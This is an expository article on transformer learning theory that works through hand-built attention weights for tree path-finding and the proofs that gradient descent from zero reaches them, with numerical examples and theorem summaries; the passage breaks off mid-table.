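# Constructing transformer weights that solve a reasoning task and proving that gradient descent reaches them

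## What the method sets out to prove

Transformers, the neural networks inside today's large language models, are fixed formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, so it is hard to say how a large model solves a problem or why training produced that solution and not another.

Some theorists study transformers small enough to analyse on paper, using reasoning tasks whose solutions they already know, such as tracing a path through a tree. They first construct explicit weights and prove that a transformer with those weights solves the task. Then they try to prove that gradient descent, starting with weights at or near zero, moves them toward the constructed ones.

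### One attention head, in numbers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, digits or the names of nodes in a graph. Each token has an embedding, a vector that stands for it inside the network. Attention heads move information between positions. Take a sequence with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, and let x be the embedding at the last position, where the network has to produce its next output. The head computes:

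ℓⱼ = xⱼᵀ W x

aⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓₙ))

o = a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + … + aₙVxₙ

The attention logit ℓⱼ is the score that the last position gives to position j. W is the query-key matrix. In a practical transformer it is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, but the logits depend only on the product, so theorists usually merge the two. The softmax in the middle line turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. These weights change with every input and are distinct from the trainable weights, which are the entries of W and V. The value matrix V determines what each position passes on, and the output o is the average of these contributions, weighted by attention. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) gives the fuller formula, which also divides the logits by a constant and adds the original embedding back to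 the output.

Suppose the sequence is A, B, C, with embeddings (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Let V be the identity matrix, and let W be zero except for the entry w that pairs A with C. At the last position, C, the logits for A, B and C are w, 0 and 0. With w = 0, each token gets a third of the attention. With w = 2, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) is mostly a copy of A. With w = 5, the weight on A is 0.987. No finite w makes it exactly 1, which is why many constructions contain a scale factor and solve the task only in the limit as that factor grows.

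### Loss, gradient descent and chain of thought

Suppose the correct output at C is the embedding of A. A loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. This example uses half the squared distance, which is 0.33 at w = 0. To reduce the loss, gradient descent computes its slope with respect to each trainable weight, multiplies that slope by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. The slope with respect to w is −0.22 at w = 0. If w is the only trainable weight and the learning rate is 1, the first step moves w to 0.22 and lowers the loss to 0.28.

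Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. It follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ is all the trainable weights and L is the loss. In the example, w keeps growing under gradient flow, but more and more slowly. At late times w is close to ½ log(12t) and the loss is close to 1/(4t); at t = 1,000, w is about 4.6 and the loss about 0.0003. So training from zero moves w toward the hand-written solution, in which w is very large. The proofs in this literature follow the same plan with far more weights, whose changes depend on one another.

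Zhang and colleagues define the population loss as the limit of the training loss as the number of training examples goes to infinity. This removes the noise of a finite sample, but experimenters can't compute it for most tasks. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove their results for the loss averaged over all trees of a given shape, then run their experiments on random batches of 256 trees.

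Many of the tasks involve a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out and then reads back before it answers. For 12 × 34, the steps might be 48, then 360, then their sum, 408. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, distinguish discrete from continuous chains of thought. In a discrete chain, the model picks a token at each step and appends that token's embedding to its input. In a continuous chain, it appends its raw output vector instead. Yang and colleagues' network uses a continuous chain.

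Yang and colleagues train the network with teacher forcing, which means that at every point in the chain it receives the correct previous steps instead of its own outputs. At test time the network has only its own earlier outputs, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. A bound on the training loss therefore does not automatically bound the network's error at test time, and Yang and colleagues need a separate theorem for that case.

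### Why a construction is not enough

Expressivity is what a network can compute for some choice of weights, while learnability concerns whether a training procedure finds such weights in reasonable time. Constructing weights that solve a task proves that the network can express a solution, but training could still stall before reaching those weights or end at different ones.

Both can happen with a single weight. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (2023) gives an example with the flow dθ/ds = θ(θ² − 1)/(θ² + 1)³. Integrating gives the loss ½(θ/(1 + θ²))², which is zero at θ = 0. The flow converges to 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1. At exactly 1 the slope is zero, so the weight stays there with a loss of 0.125. A weight that starts at 2 grows without limit, but its loss still falls toward zero.

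Transformers show the same dependence on their initial weights. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which any of several circuits (groups of weights that together carry out an operation) could solve the task. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, and sharp boundaries separated initial weights that led to different circuits.

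Stalling is common in practice too. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of transformer ability with trained networks on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy, most of which rested on handcrafted constructions. One task, two-hop induction, requires looking up a token earlier in the sequence and then looking up whatever followed it. Nearly every theory that covers this task predicts that it is easy, but a four-layer transformer learned it only at the smallest input size, 8, and never learned the three-hop version. On parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd, the network did not even fit its training data. Only 256 binary strings of length 8 exist, yet training accuracy on 65,536 examples of that length lay between 49.7% and 59.1%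 across five runs. Altabaa and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and the largest training set, so these failures do not prove that no amount of training would work.

Multiplication is better evidence that training can fail to find good weights, because in this case such weights certainly exist. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers and four heads to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Trained only on problems and answers, it got fewer than 1% right. They then trained the same architecture on examples with written-out steps, deleting some of the steps at each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remained. That network got 100% right, and by the end it was also answering directly. So the architecture can represent the solution, but direct training did not find it. A larger network,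 with 12 layers and eight heads, also stayed under 1% with direct training. Direct training learned the outer digits of the product early, but the loss on four middle digits plateaued and never came down.

If no weights solve a task, no training procedure can find any. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, prove that no such weights exist for one version of the task of labelling a point by majority vote among its K nearest neighbours. For odd K of 3 or more, every one-layer transformer of the type they study gets some input wrong if it must answer without a chain of thought. When the model can use a chain of thought to pick out one neighbour at a time, they construct weights that solve the task and prove that gradient descent recovers them in a simplified training setup.

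### Three kinds of theorem

The phrase "transformers can provably solve this task" may refer to any of three results, which support quite different conclusions about a trained network.

An existence theorem proves that some setting of the weights solves the task. Yang and colleagues prove one for tracing a path from a leaf of a tree back to its root: a one-layer network with a suitable query-key matrix outputs the right path for any tree, in the limit as a scale factor goes to infinity. They note that this leaves open whether training can produce such a network. The theorem shows that the architecture can solve the task, but if a trained network solves it, the theorem is not evidence that the network uses the constructed method.

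A loss theorem proves that training drives the loss to zero, or to its lowest possible value. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved this for very wide networks. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proved it for transformers whose width and depth go to infinity, trained by gradient flow with a small penalty on large weights. Under their assumptions, such theorems rule out training getting stuck at a higher loss. They need not show how the network solves the task or whether it solves new instances, and the 2018 paper lists test loss among its open problems. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) keeps the output layer fixed because a large enough layer on top of the attention head can bring the training loss to zero almost on its own, in which case the result doesn't show what attention learned.

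The choice of loss also matters. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) train a network on depth-first search, which follows edges to unvisited nodes and backs up at dead ends. When a node has several unvisited neighbours, any of them is a legal next move, but each training example shows only one. No network can predict that choice with certainty, so the training loss can never reach zero. Ma and Sojoudi therefore define a second loss that accepts every legal move, and prove that it goes to zero for all graphs with the given number of nodes.

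A weight theorem establishes that the weights approach the constructed ones. If the construction needs an infinite scale factor, the weights have no finite limit and can only approach the construction's pattern. Yang and colleagues track a matrix that compares every node with every other. During training, its diagonal entries, which match a node with itself, keep growing while the rest stay small, as in the construction. Their theorem bounds the loss, and the result about the weights comes from its proof. Zhang and colleagues, who study linear regression on examples in the prompt, get a finite limit and write it down exactly.

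This is the most informative of the three results because anyone who knows the final weights can work out what the algorithm does on inputs that were not in training. Yang and colleagues use it to show that their network handles trees of other shapes. Zhang and colleagues use it to predict that their trained network fails when the inputs in the prompt follow a different distribution from those in training. However, these results are proved only in narrow settings. For instance, Ma and Sojoudi set the first of their two layers by hand and train only part of the second.

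Proving that gradient descent drives the loss to zero does not prove that the weights converge to the constructed ones. In the one-weight example above, when the weight starts at 2, the loss approaches zero while the weight's distance from the solution at 0 grows without bound.

### From expressivity to training

Researchers first studied what transformers can express. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló showed in 2019 that a transformer allowed to write intermediate tokens can in principle carry out any computation. Yun and colleagues showed in 2020 that large enough transformers can approximate essentially any function from sequences to sequences, and in 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language that mirrors what transformer layers do. In 2022 Akyürek and colleagues and, separately, von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights with which a transformer performs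 gradient descent on examples in its own prompt. Researchers mostly did not ask how a network might acquire such weights, and *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* still noted this gap in 2024. *ALTA*, a compiler-based analysis from the same year, treated expressibility and learnability as separate questions.

The first proofs about what training finds date from 2022 and 2023. Jelassi, Sander and Li, in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), showed that a one-layer image model trained by gradient descent learns which patches of an image belong together. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), took up the 2022 constructions and located the points where the training loss is flat or lowest. For one layer, they proved that the lowest point carries out a step of gradient descent.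 *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) objects that locating such points does not prove that a training method reaches them. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2023 that training does reach such a point for a single layer.

Work on reasoning tasks followed from 2024. Wen and colleagues, and Kim and Suzuki, analysed one-layer, single-head transformers that learn parity from written-out steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends Kim and Suzuki's setting to training that gradually removes the steps. In 2025, Yang and colleagues studied trees and two cooperating heads. Zhu and colleagues took an earlier hand-built two-layer network that decides which nodes of a graph are reachable, and asked whether gradient methods lead to it. They proved that gradient flow does for a simplified version of the network.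 Ma and Sojoudi's November 2026 paper on graph search comes with versions of all its proofs verified by the proof checker Lean.

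## Writing weights by hand for path-finding in a tree

Path-finding in a tree suits hand-built weights because the solution is easy to state. The network receives the tree's edges in random order, the root, and a goal leaf. In the backward task it outputs the path from the goal to the root, and in the forward task the path from the root to the goal. The task comes from Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), who in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* trained a six-layer network to output each next node on the forward path without writing out intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues use a single attention layer that writes out these steps.

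The running example is a binary tree of depth 3, with nodes 1 to 15. Node 1 is the root, each node i from 1 to 7 has children 2i and 2i + 1, and the goal is node 8. The backward path is 8, 4, 2, 1.

### The backward task

Each node i has an embedding uᵢ. Yang and colleagues represent each edge as one input column, with the parent's embedding on top of the child's. The pair (4, 8) denotes the column with u₄ on top of u₈. Two more columns follow the edges, (0, 1) for the root and (8, 0) for the goal, where 0 is a blank, here a vector of zeros. The example tree has 14 edges, so the input has 16 columns.

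The upper half of the last column holds the current node, which at the start is the goal. The single attention head compares it with the lower half of every column. Let x be the upper half of the last column and yⱼ the lower half of column j. The attention logit of column j is:

ℓⱼ = yⱼᵀ B x

B is one block of the query-key matrix, and the other blocks are zero. The value matrix is the identity, so the head averages whole columns.

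The construction uses a matrix B that satisfies AᵀBA = αI, where the columns of A are the node embeddings uᵢ, I is the identity matrix and α is a scale factor. So uᵢᵀBuⱼ equals α when i = j and 0 otherwise. An input column therefore gets the logit α if the current node is its child, and 0 otherwise.

At the first step the current node is 8. Only the column (4, 8) has 8 in its lower half, so its logit is α and the other 15 logits are 0. Its attention weight is e^α/(e^α + 15), which is 0.06 at α = 0, 0.91 at α = 5 and 0.999 at α = 10. As α grows, the output approaches (4, 8). The network appends this output to its input as a seventeenth column. The upper half of the last column is now 4, so the same weights select (2, 4) at the second step and (1, 2) at the third. The upper halves of the three outputs are 4, 2 and 1, which are the rest of the path.

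The network has no stopping mechanism, so Yang and colleagues set the number of steps to the length of the path. A fourth step would find the root column (0, 1) and copy a blank into the upper half.

A suitable B exists whenever the node embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With one-hot embeddings (a single 1, in a different place for each node), B is αI. If different nodes' embeddings have nonzero dot products, B has to correct for them. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1) have dot product 1, but B = α[[1, −1], [−1, 2]] still gives α for each node paired with itself and 0 for the two nodes paired with each other. Linear independence requires the embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as there are nodes in the vocabulary.

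Induction over the steps proves that the construction works. Suppose the columns written so far are correct. Every node except the root is the child in exactly one edge, and the lower halves of the written columns contain only nodes that the path has already left. So exactly one column matches the current node, and in the limit the head copies it. The proof doesn't depend on how many children a node has, so it covers every tree whose nodes come from the vocabulary, not only binary ones.

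At finite α, the columns written at earlier steps are slightly wrong, and the errors build up. With one-hot embeddings and α = 5, the right column in the example gets attention weights of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.81 at the three steps. With correct previous columns, as under teacher forcing, the weights would be 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90. At α = 10 they all stay above 0.999. The errors vanish as α grows because the error in a written column shrinks roughly like e^−α, while the next step's logits multiply it by α, and αe^−α goes to zero.

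Larger trees need a larger scale α. With l edges, the right column gets weight e^α/(e^α + l + k) at step k if the earlier columns are correct. For 1,000 edges, its weight at the first step is only 0.13 with α = 5, but 0.96 with α = 10. To keep the weight fixed, α has to grow with the logarithm of the number of edges.

### What the edge embedding contributes

Because both ends of an edge share one column, a head can match the child 8 and copy its parent 4. If 4 and 8 were separate tokens, a head that matched 8 would copy 8 instead of the parent beside it. Ma and Sojoudi give a lower bound on layer size for a related task on directed graphs, where the network has to find the one edge that leaves a given node and name the node it leads to. They measure size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. With separate tokens, the size of a one-layer transformer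 must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. Such a layer scores each token without information about its neighbour, so the last position has to receive enough bits to recover the end of any edge.

The bound matters little for trees, because a tree has fewer edges than nodes and linearly independent embeddings already have one dimension per node. It is an obstacle on dense graphs, where the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Ma and Sojoudi avoid the bound by adding a second layer. Their first layer only copies the preceding token, so that the position of an edge's end node also holds the edge's start node. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the first layer of their trained network does the same.

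### Why the forward path needs the backward path first

On the way up the tree, each node has one parent, so the network has no choice to make. On the way down to node 8 in the example tree, it must choose between two children at each of three nodes, and the edges at node 1 are the same whichever leaf is the goal. A network that chose children at random would reach node 8 one time in eight.

Trained networks run into this difficulty even when there is only one choice to make. In a star graph, several paths leave a central node and one of them ends at the goal. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two-path star graphs with standard next-token prediction. Accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing at the central node, however much training data they used. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes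 a straightforward solution, which is to trace the unique path back from the goal and then reverse it.

Yang and colleagues have the network write this procedure out. If the path has m edges, the network takes m steps to climb from the goal to the root and m more to come back down. Writing the backward path serves the same purpose as the extra layers in Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network, which climbs one level per layer without writing anything.

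### Two heads for the forward task

In the forward construction, the goal column is (0, 8) instead of (8, 0), so the current node sits in the lower half of the last column. Every column also gets a third part, a stage token, which is s_b ("backward") for the goal column and s_f ("forward") for the edges and the root column. The blank is no longer a vector of zeros, because the heads need to detect it.

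One head walks the path, and the other decides which stage token to write next. Call them the path head and the stage head. The path head looks for a column with the current node in its lower half and copies that column upside down. From the edge (4, 8) it writes (8, 4), which makes 4 the new current node. The full run for the example takes six steps:

| Step | Column the path head copies | Column written | Stage token written |
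|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edge (4, 8) | (8, 4) | s_b |
| 2 | edge (2, 4) | (4, 2) | s_b |
| 3 | edge (1, 2) | (2, 1) | s_b |
| 4 | (2, 1), from step 3 | (1, 2) | s_f |
| 5 | (4, 2), from step 2 | (2, 4) | s_f |
| 6 | (8, 4), from step 1 | (4, 8) | s_f |

The lower halves are 4, 2, 1 on the way up and 2, 4, 8 on the way down. The network uses the same look-up in both directions, but it reads from the edge list on the way up and from its own earlier steps on the way down.

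The path head has to compare stage tokens as well as nodes, because the current node can match more than one column. At step 2, for example, the current node, 4, is in the lower half of both the edge (2, 4) and the column (8, 4) that the network has just written. The head must copy the edge to continue the climb, since copying the written column would lead back to 8.

Its logit for a column is the sum of three terms, each with its own trainable matrix:

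- B₂ adds α₁ if the column's lower half is the current node.
- B₁ subtracts aα₁ if the column's upper half is blank, which is true only of the root and goal columns.
- B₃ compares stage tokens. If the last column carries s_b, columns with s_f gain b₂α₁ and columns with s_b lose b₂α₁. If the last column carries s_f, columns with s_b gain b₁α₁ and columns with s_f lose b₁α₁.

Here α₁ is the head's scale factor, and a, b₁ and b₂ are positive constants. Adding the terms gives the logits below, in multiples of α₁. The turning point, step 4 in the example, is the first step after the climb reaches the root.

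| Column | Climb | Turning point | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge with the current node as child | 1 + b₂ | no such edge | 1 − b₁ |
| Any other edge | b₂ | b₂ | −b₁ |
| Root column | b₂ − a | 1 + b₂ − a | −a − b₁ |
| Goal column | −a − b₂ | −a − b₂ | b₁ − a |
| Newest column | 1 − b₂ | 1 − b₂ | 1 − b₁ |
| Climb column that ends in the current node | (the newest) | (the newest) | 1 + b₁ |
| Any other column from the climb | −b₂ | −b₂ | b₁ |

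During the climb, the correct edge scores higher than the newest column as long as b₂ is above 0. At the first step, the goal column is itself the newest and scores 1 − a − b₂, which is lower still. At the turning point, no edge has the root as its child, but the root column (0, 1) and the newest column, (2, 1) in the example, both have the root in their lower half. Copying the root column would write a blank where the next node should be. The penalty a prevents this, and the newest column scores highest if b₂ is below a/2. During the descent, the matching column from the climb scores higher than the edge and the newest column if b₁ is above 0.

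The stage head has the same kind of query-key matrix, with the scale α₂ and some signs reversed. It adds α₂ for a match with the current node and another α₂ for a blank upper half. Columns whose stage token equals the current one gain c₂α₂ during the climb or c₁α₂ during the descent, and columns with the other token lose the same amount. It copies only the stage token of the column it attends to. In multiples of α₂, its main logits are:

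| Column | Its stage token | Climb | Turning point | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root column | s_f | 1 − c₂ | 2 − c₂ | 1 + c₁ |
| Edge with the current node as child | s_f | 1 − c₂ | no such edge | 1 + c₁ |
| Goal column | s_b | 1 + c₂ | 1 + c₂ | 1 − c₁ |
| Newest column | the current one | 1 + c₂ | 1 + c₂ | 1 + c₁ |
| Climb column that ends in the current node | s_b | (the newest) | (the newest) | 1 − c₁ |

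All remaining columns score at least 1 below the highest. During the climb, the goal column and the newest column tie for the top score, which is harmless because both carry s_b. At the first step they are the same column, with a score of 2 + c₂. The root column gets both bonuses only when the current node is the root, so its score signals the end of the climb. That score, 2 − c₂, beats 1 + c₂ if c₂ is below 1/2, and the stage head then writes s_f. From then on every top-scoring column carries s_f, so the stage never switches back.

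Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues combines these conditions. It states that the output approaches the correct sequence as α₁ and α₂ go to infinity, provided that 0 < a ≤ 1, b₁ > 0, b₂ is between 0 and a/2, and c₂ is between 0 and 1/2. The printed theorem lists b₁ > 0 twice and puts no condition on c₁, so the second b₁ looks like a misprint for c₁. If c₁ were 0, three columns with s_f and two with s_b would tie for the top score during the descent, and the stage head would write a blend of the two tokens. The summary below the theorem also swaps parent and child when it describes the descent. According to the logits in the proof, the path head copies the column (child, current node) from the climb, as in the example.

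The constants also determine how large the scale has to be. The right column leads by 2b₂α₁ during the climb and by (a − 2b₂)α₁ at the turning point, so a larger b₂ widens the first lead and narrows the second. With a = 1, the smaller lead is largest at b₂ = 1/4, where both are α₁/2. The same calculation for the stage head gives c₂ = 1/4. Gradient descent started from zero also approaches 1/4 for both constants, and 1 for a. Because the lead is half the scale, the forward task needs about twice the scale of the backward task. At the turning point in the example, with a = 1 and b₂ = 1/4, the path head puts a weight of 0.91 on the right column at α₁ = 10. The weight reaches 0.999 at α₁ = 20.

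### The general recipe

Both constructions follow a pattern that recurs in hand-built transformers, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects many examples of it. The designer first divides each vector into slots with fixed meanings, such as parent, child and stage token in the tree constructions. One slot serves as an address and the others as contents.

The query-key matrix then compares the address the current position needs with the address in every column. The designer chooses its entries so that the right column outscores all others by some gap γ. By a bound quoted in *The Transformer Cookbook*, the attention weights over n positions differ in total by at most 2ne^−γ from weights that select only the right column. For the first backward step, with 16 columns and a gap of 10, the bound is 0.0015 and the actual difference is 0.0014.

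Addresses do not have to be linearly independent. Random sign vectors are nearly orthogonal in a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the number of addresses. Even two numbers per address can be enough. If column j holds j and j², a query for column q can give it the score 2qj − j², which is highest at j = q. For q = 3, columns 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Yang and colleagues use a much wider embedding, which lets them set the logit for each pair of nodes independently of all the others.

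The value matrix determines what a head copies. In the backward construction, it copies the whole column. The path head's value matrix swaps parent and child, and the stage head's keeps only the stage token.

Induction over the steps completes the proof. The designer states what the input looks like after k correct steps, checks that exactly one column then has the highest logit (or that all the tied columns hold the same contents), and shows that copying that column produces the input expected after k + 1 steps. Most of the effort goes into listing the other columns that might have the highest logit, as in the tables above. The constants a, b₂ and c₂ are chosen to keep the logits of particular columns on that list below the correct column's.

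The remaining error comes from the softmax. The tree networks have no feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately and can round a nearly correct value to the exact one. They also have no discrete chain of thought, which has a similar effect because picking the most likely token discards the small contributions of the wrong ones.

Many constructions avoid the problem by replacing the softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, use hard attention to build transformers that write out a depth-first search or Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm step by step, with at most two layers and two heads. They then build the depth-first network into a four-layer transformer that computes the Strahler number, a measure of how heavily a tree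 branches, in 2n − 1 steps for a tree with n nodes.

Dutta and colleagues set out to prove only that such networks exist, and hard attention has no drawback for that purpose. It would be useless in a proof about gradient descent, because a small change in the query-key matrix almost never changes which position scores highest. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. This is why theorists who want to prove learnability keep the softmax.

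## Following gradient descent from zero to the constructed weights

For the backward task, Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent started at B = 0 moves the weights toward the pattern of the construction, in which each node has a large logit with itself and a small one with every other node. Their Theorem 3 covers teacher forcing on the population loss, averaged over perfect binary trees of a fixed depth m. Each tree's N nodes carry distinct labels drawn at random from a vocabulary of S. For any learning rate η up to 1 and any target ε up to 1, the loss falls below ε and stays there after at most

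T = O( (mS / (ηε)) · log(Nm/ε) )

iterations. The O hides a constant factor.

The running example is again the depth-3 tree with goal node 8 and backward path 8, 4, 2, 1. Here S = 15, so every training tree uses all 15 labels in a random arrangement. The learning rate is 1.

### From a matrix to two numbers

The proof starts with the change of variables H = AᵀBA, where the columns of A are the node embeddings. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the logit of a column whose child is i when the current node is j, and the loss depends on B only through these entries. Yang and colleagues also assume that the embeddings are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), as one-hot embeddings are. A gradient step on B then changes H exactly as a gradient step on H would, so it is enough to track H.

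In the example, H has 225 entries, but by symmetry they take only two values, μ on the diagonal and ν off it. Swapping two labels everywhere leaves the training distribution unchanged, because every arrangement of labels is equally likely. So if H treats all labels alike, its gradient does too. H starts as the zero matrix, which treats all labels alike, so it continues to do so after every step.

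The proof tracks these two values. Ma and Sojoudi take the same step for depth-first search. Their training data are fully symmetric, so weights that treat all nodes alike continue to do so under gradient flow.

### The first gradient

At the start, each of the 16 input columns has an attention weight of 1/16, so the output is their average. The correct column is (4, 8). The squared distance between the output and this column is 1.80, and the loss at this reasoning step is half that, 0.90.

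The slope for the right column's logit has a simple form. The right column is itself the target, so more attention to it moves the output straight toward the target. The slope is minus the attention weight on that column times the squared distance, which is −1.80/16 = −0.112. Node 8 is the goal in one training tree out of 15, so this reasoning step contributes −0.112/15 = −0.0075 to the slope for H₈₈. (Lemma 3 of Yang and colleagues gives this slope as a sum of three terms. An extra factor of (S − 3)/(S − 1) in one of them appears to be a slip, and changes the result by less than 1%.)

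The wrong columns do not all behave alike:

| Column | Slope for its logit |
|---|---|
| (4, 8), the right column | −0.112 |
| (4, 9), the sibling's edge | −0.050 |
| Each of the other 12 edges | +0.013 |
| Root column | +0.005 |

The sibling's slope is negative because its edge contains the right parent, which is half of the right answer. In this one tree, gradient descent would therefore raise the sibling's logit too. If every training tree had the same labels, the entry that pairs 9 with 8 would rise at first. With random labels, the sibling of 8 is equally likely to be any of the 14 other nodes, and the average slope over the 14 wrong nodes is positive (+0.0005 after division by 15).

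The second and third reasoning steps give similar numbers. Summed over all three steps, the slope is −0.0215 for a diagonal entry and +0.0015 for an off-diagonal one, so the first update sets μ to 0.0215 and ν to −0.0015.

The diagonal entry also rises at every later iteration, because the slope of the loss with respect to it is always minus a product of two positive numbers. This product is small early in training, when the attention weight on the right column is small, and again late in training, when the squared distance is small. The entry grows fastest in between, when the right column has about a third of the attention.

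Following the two numbers through training gives these approximate values:

| Iteration | μ (diagonal) | ν (off-diagonal) | Attention on the right column, first reasoning step | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.0 | −0.13 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | −0.38 | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | −0.46 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

### Induction over training time

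A table like this covers one tree size. To cover all sizes, Yang and colleagues use induction over training iterations. They choose a statement about the weights that holds at the start, then show that if it holds up to iteration t, the gradient at t ensures that it also holds at t + 1. Because the slope is small for different reasons early and late in training, they split training into two phases, each with its own induction hypothesis.

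Phase I lasts until the right column has half of the attention at the first reasoning step. The example gets there at about iteration 60. What makes this phase awkward is that a wrong node can have more attention than the right one. Under teacher forcing, the columns already written repeat nodes that the path has left, so such a node occurs in two lower halves while the current node occurs in one. At this stage Yang and colleagues cannot show that the off-diagonal entries fall, and they settle for a limit on how fast those entries can rise. The hypothesis is

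Hⱼⱼ ≥ 0 and Hᵢⱼ ≤ (9/(N − 1)) · Hⱼⱼ for every i ≠ j.

The proof shows by induction that each off-diagonal entry is at most 9/(N − 1) times the diagonal entry. This holds at the start because every entry is zero. If it holds up to iteration t, then the right column has at least half as much attention as any wrong node, and no wrong node has more than 2/N. Substituting these bounds into the gradient formulas shows that the next change in an off-diagonal entry is at most 9/(N − 1) times the next change in the diagonal entry, so the inequality still holds after the update. A separate lemma shows that negative off-diagonal entries have magnitude at most 19/(S − 1) times the diagonal entry.

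The length of the phase follows by division. An iteration adds at least mη/(2S(N + m)) to the diagonal entry, and that entry cannot pass 3 log((N + 1)/2) before the right column has half the attention. So phase I takes at most

T₁ ≤ (6S(N + m)/(mη)) · log((N + 1)/2)

iterations, which is 1,123 in the example.

In phase II the right column already has a clear lead, so the argument is easier. The new induction hypothesis is that, at every iteration, the off-diagonal entries fall and the diagonal entry gains at least ηε/(4mS). If this holds at one iteration, the right column has more attention at the next one and the wrong columns have less. The inequalities that determined the gradient's signs then hold by a wider margin, so the hypothesis holds at that iteration too.

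Phase II ends when the attention weight on the right column exceeds 1 − √(ε/(2m)) at every reasoning step. For m = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.96. The loss at each step is at most twice the square of the missing attention, so over m steps it is at most 2m · ε/(2m) = ε. Dividing the distance that the diagonal still has to climb by its smallest gain per iteration gives

T₂ − T₁ ≤ (12mS/(ηε)) · log( (N + m − 1)(√(2m/ε) − 1) ).

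This is the larger of the two bounds when ε is small, and it produces the rate in Theorem 3.

In the example with ε = 0.01, the second bound is about 323,000 iterations, but training takes about 500. The bound is much larger mainly because the proof uses the phase's smallest gain for every iteration, while the real gains are hundreds of times larger near the start of the phase.

A rough estimate for late training comes closer. Once nearly all attention is on the right column, the diagonal entry grows by about 2ηL/S per iteration, where L is the loss, and L shrinks like e^−2μ. Together these give

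L ≈ S/(4ηt),

or 0.00038 at iteration 10,000, in line with the table. On this estimate the number of iterations needed is about S/(4ηε), with no logarithm and no factor m. The factor S stays, because a given label is the current node in only one out of S trees at each reasoning step, so each label's own entries get only that share of the training signal.

### Weights that never settle

As in the one-weight example, the loss reaches zero only in the limit, and μ grows logarithmically without bound. Late in training, increasing μ by 1 multiplies the total number of iterations by about seven. Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, showing that the diagonal is at least log(√(2m/ε) − 1) once the loss has reached ε. This bound is 3.2 for ε = 0.01 and goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

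The weights have no finite limit, so "converges to the construction" can only refer to the whole family H = αI, with one matrix for each scale α. But in the example, the trained H moves away from this family. Its distance from the nearest member depends only on the off-diagonal entries and grows from about 2 at iteration 50 to nearly 7 at iteration 10,000, because ν keeps falling.

A weaker result holds, and it is enough. The attention and the outputs converge to the construction's, with all the attention weight on the right column. The entries also keep the construction's pattern. Yang and colleagues bound the size of a negative off-diagonal entry by 4/(S − 1) times the diagonal plus a term of order log(N)/S. In the example, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal size is about 1 to 15. The off-diagonal entries are harmless because they are negative, so they lower the logits of the wrong edges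 and widen the right column's lead.

### The forward task

The forward construction has two heads with three trainable matrices each, and Theorem 5 covers their training from zero. The heads train at the same time, but the proof can treat them separately because neither head's weights affect the other's gradient. The fixed value matrices restrict the path head to nodes and the stage head to stage tokens. Teacher forcing gives each head the correct previous columns, whatever the other head would have written, so the heads depend on each other only at test time.

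Symmetry again removes most of the variables. With S = 25, the size in the experiments, the six matrices give 2,558 entries that matter, and these take only 14 different values. Six of the 14 stay small. The other eight correspond to the constants of the construction:

| Entry | What it does | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Path head: match with the current node, α₁ | Raises columns with the current node in the lower half | Rises throughout |
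| Path head: blank upper half, −aα₁ | Lowers the root and goal columns | Falls; a approaches 1 |
| Path head: s_f columns during the climb, b₂α₁ | Favours edges over written columns | Falls, then rises; b₂ approaches 1/4 |
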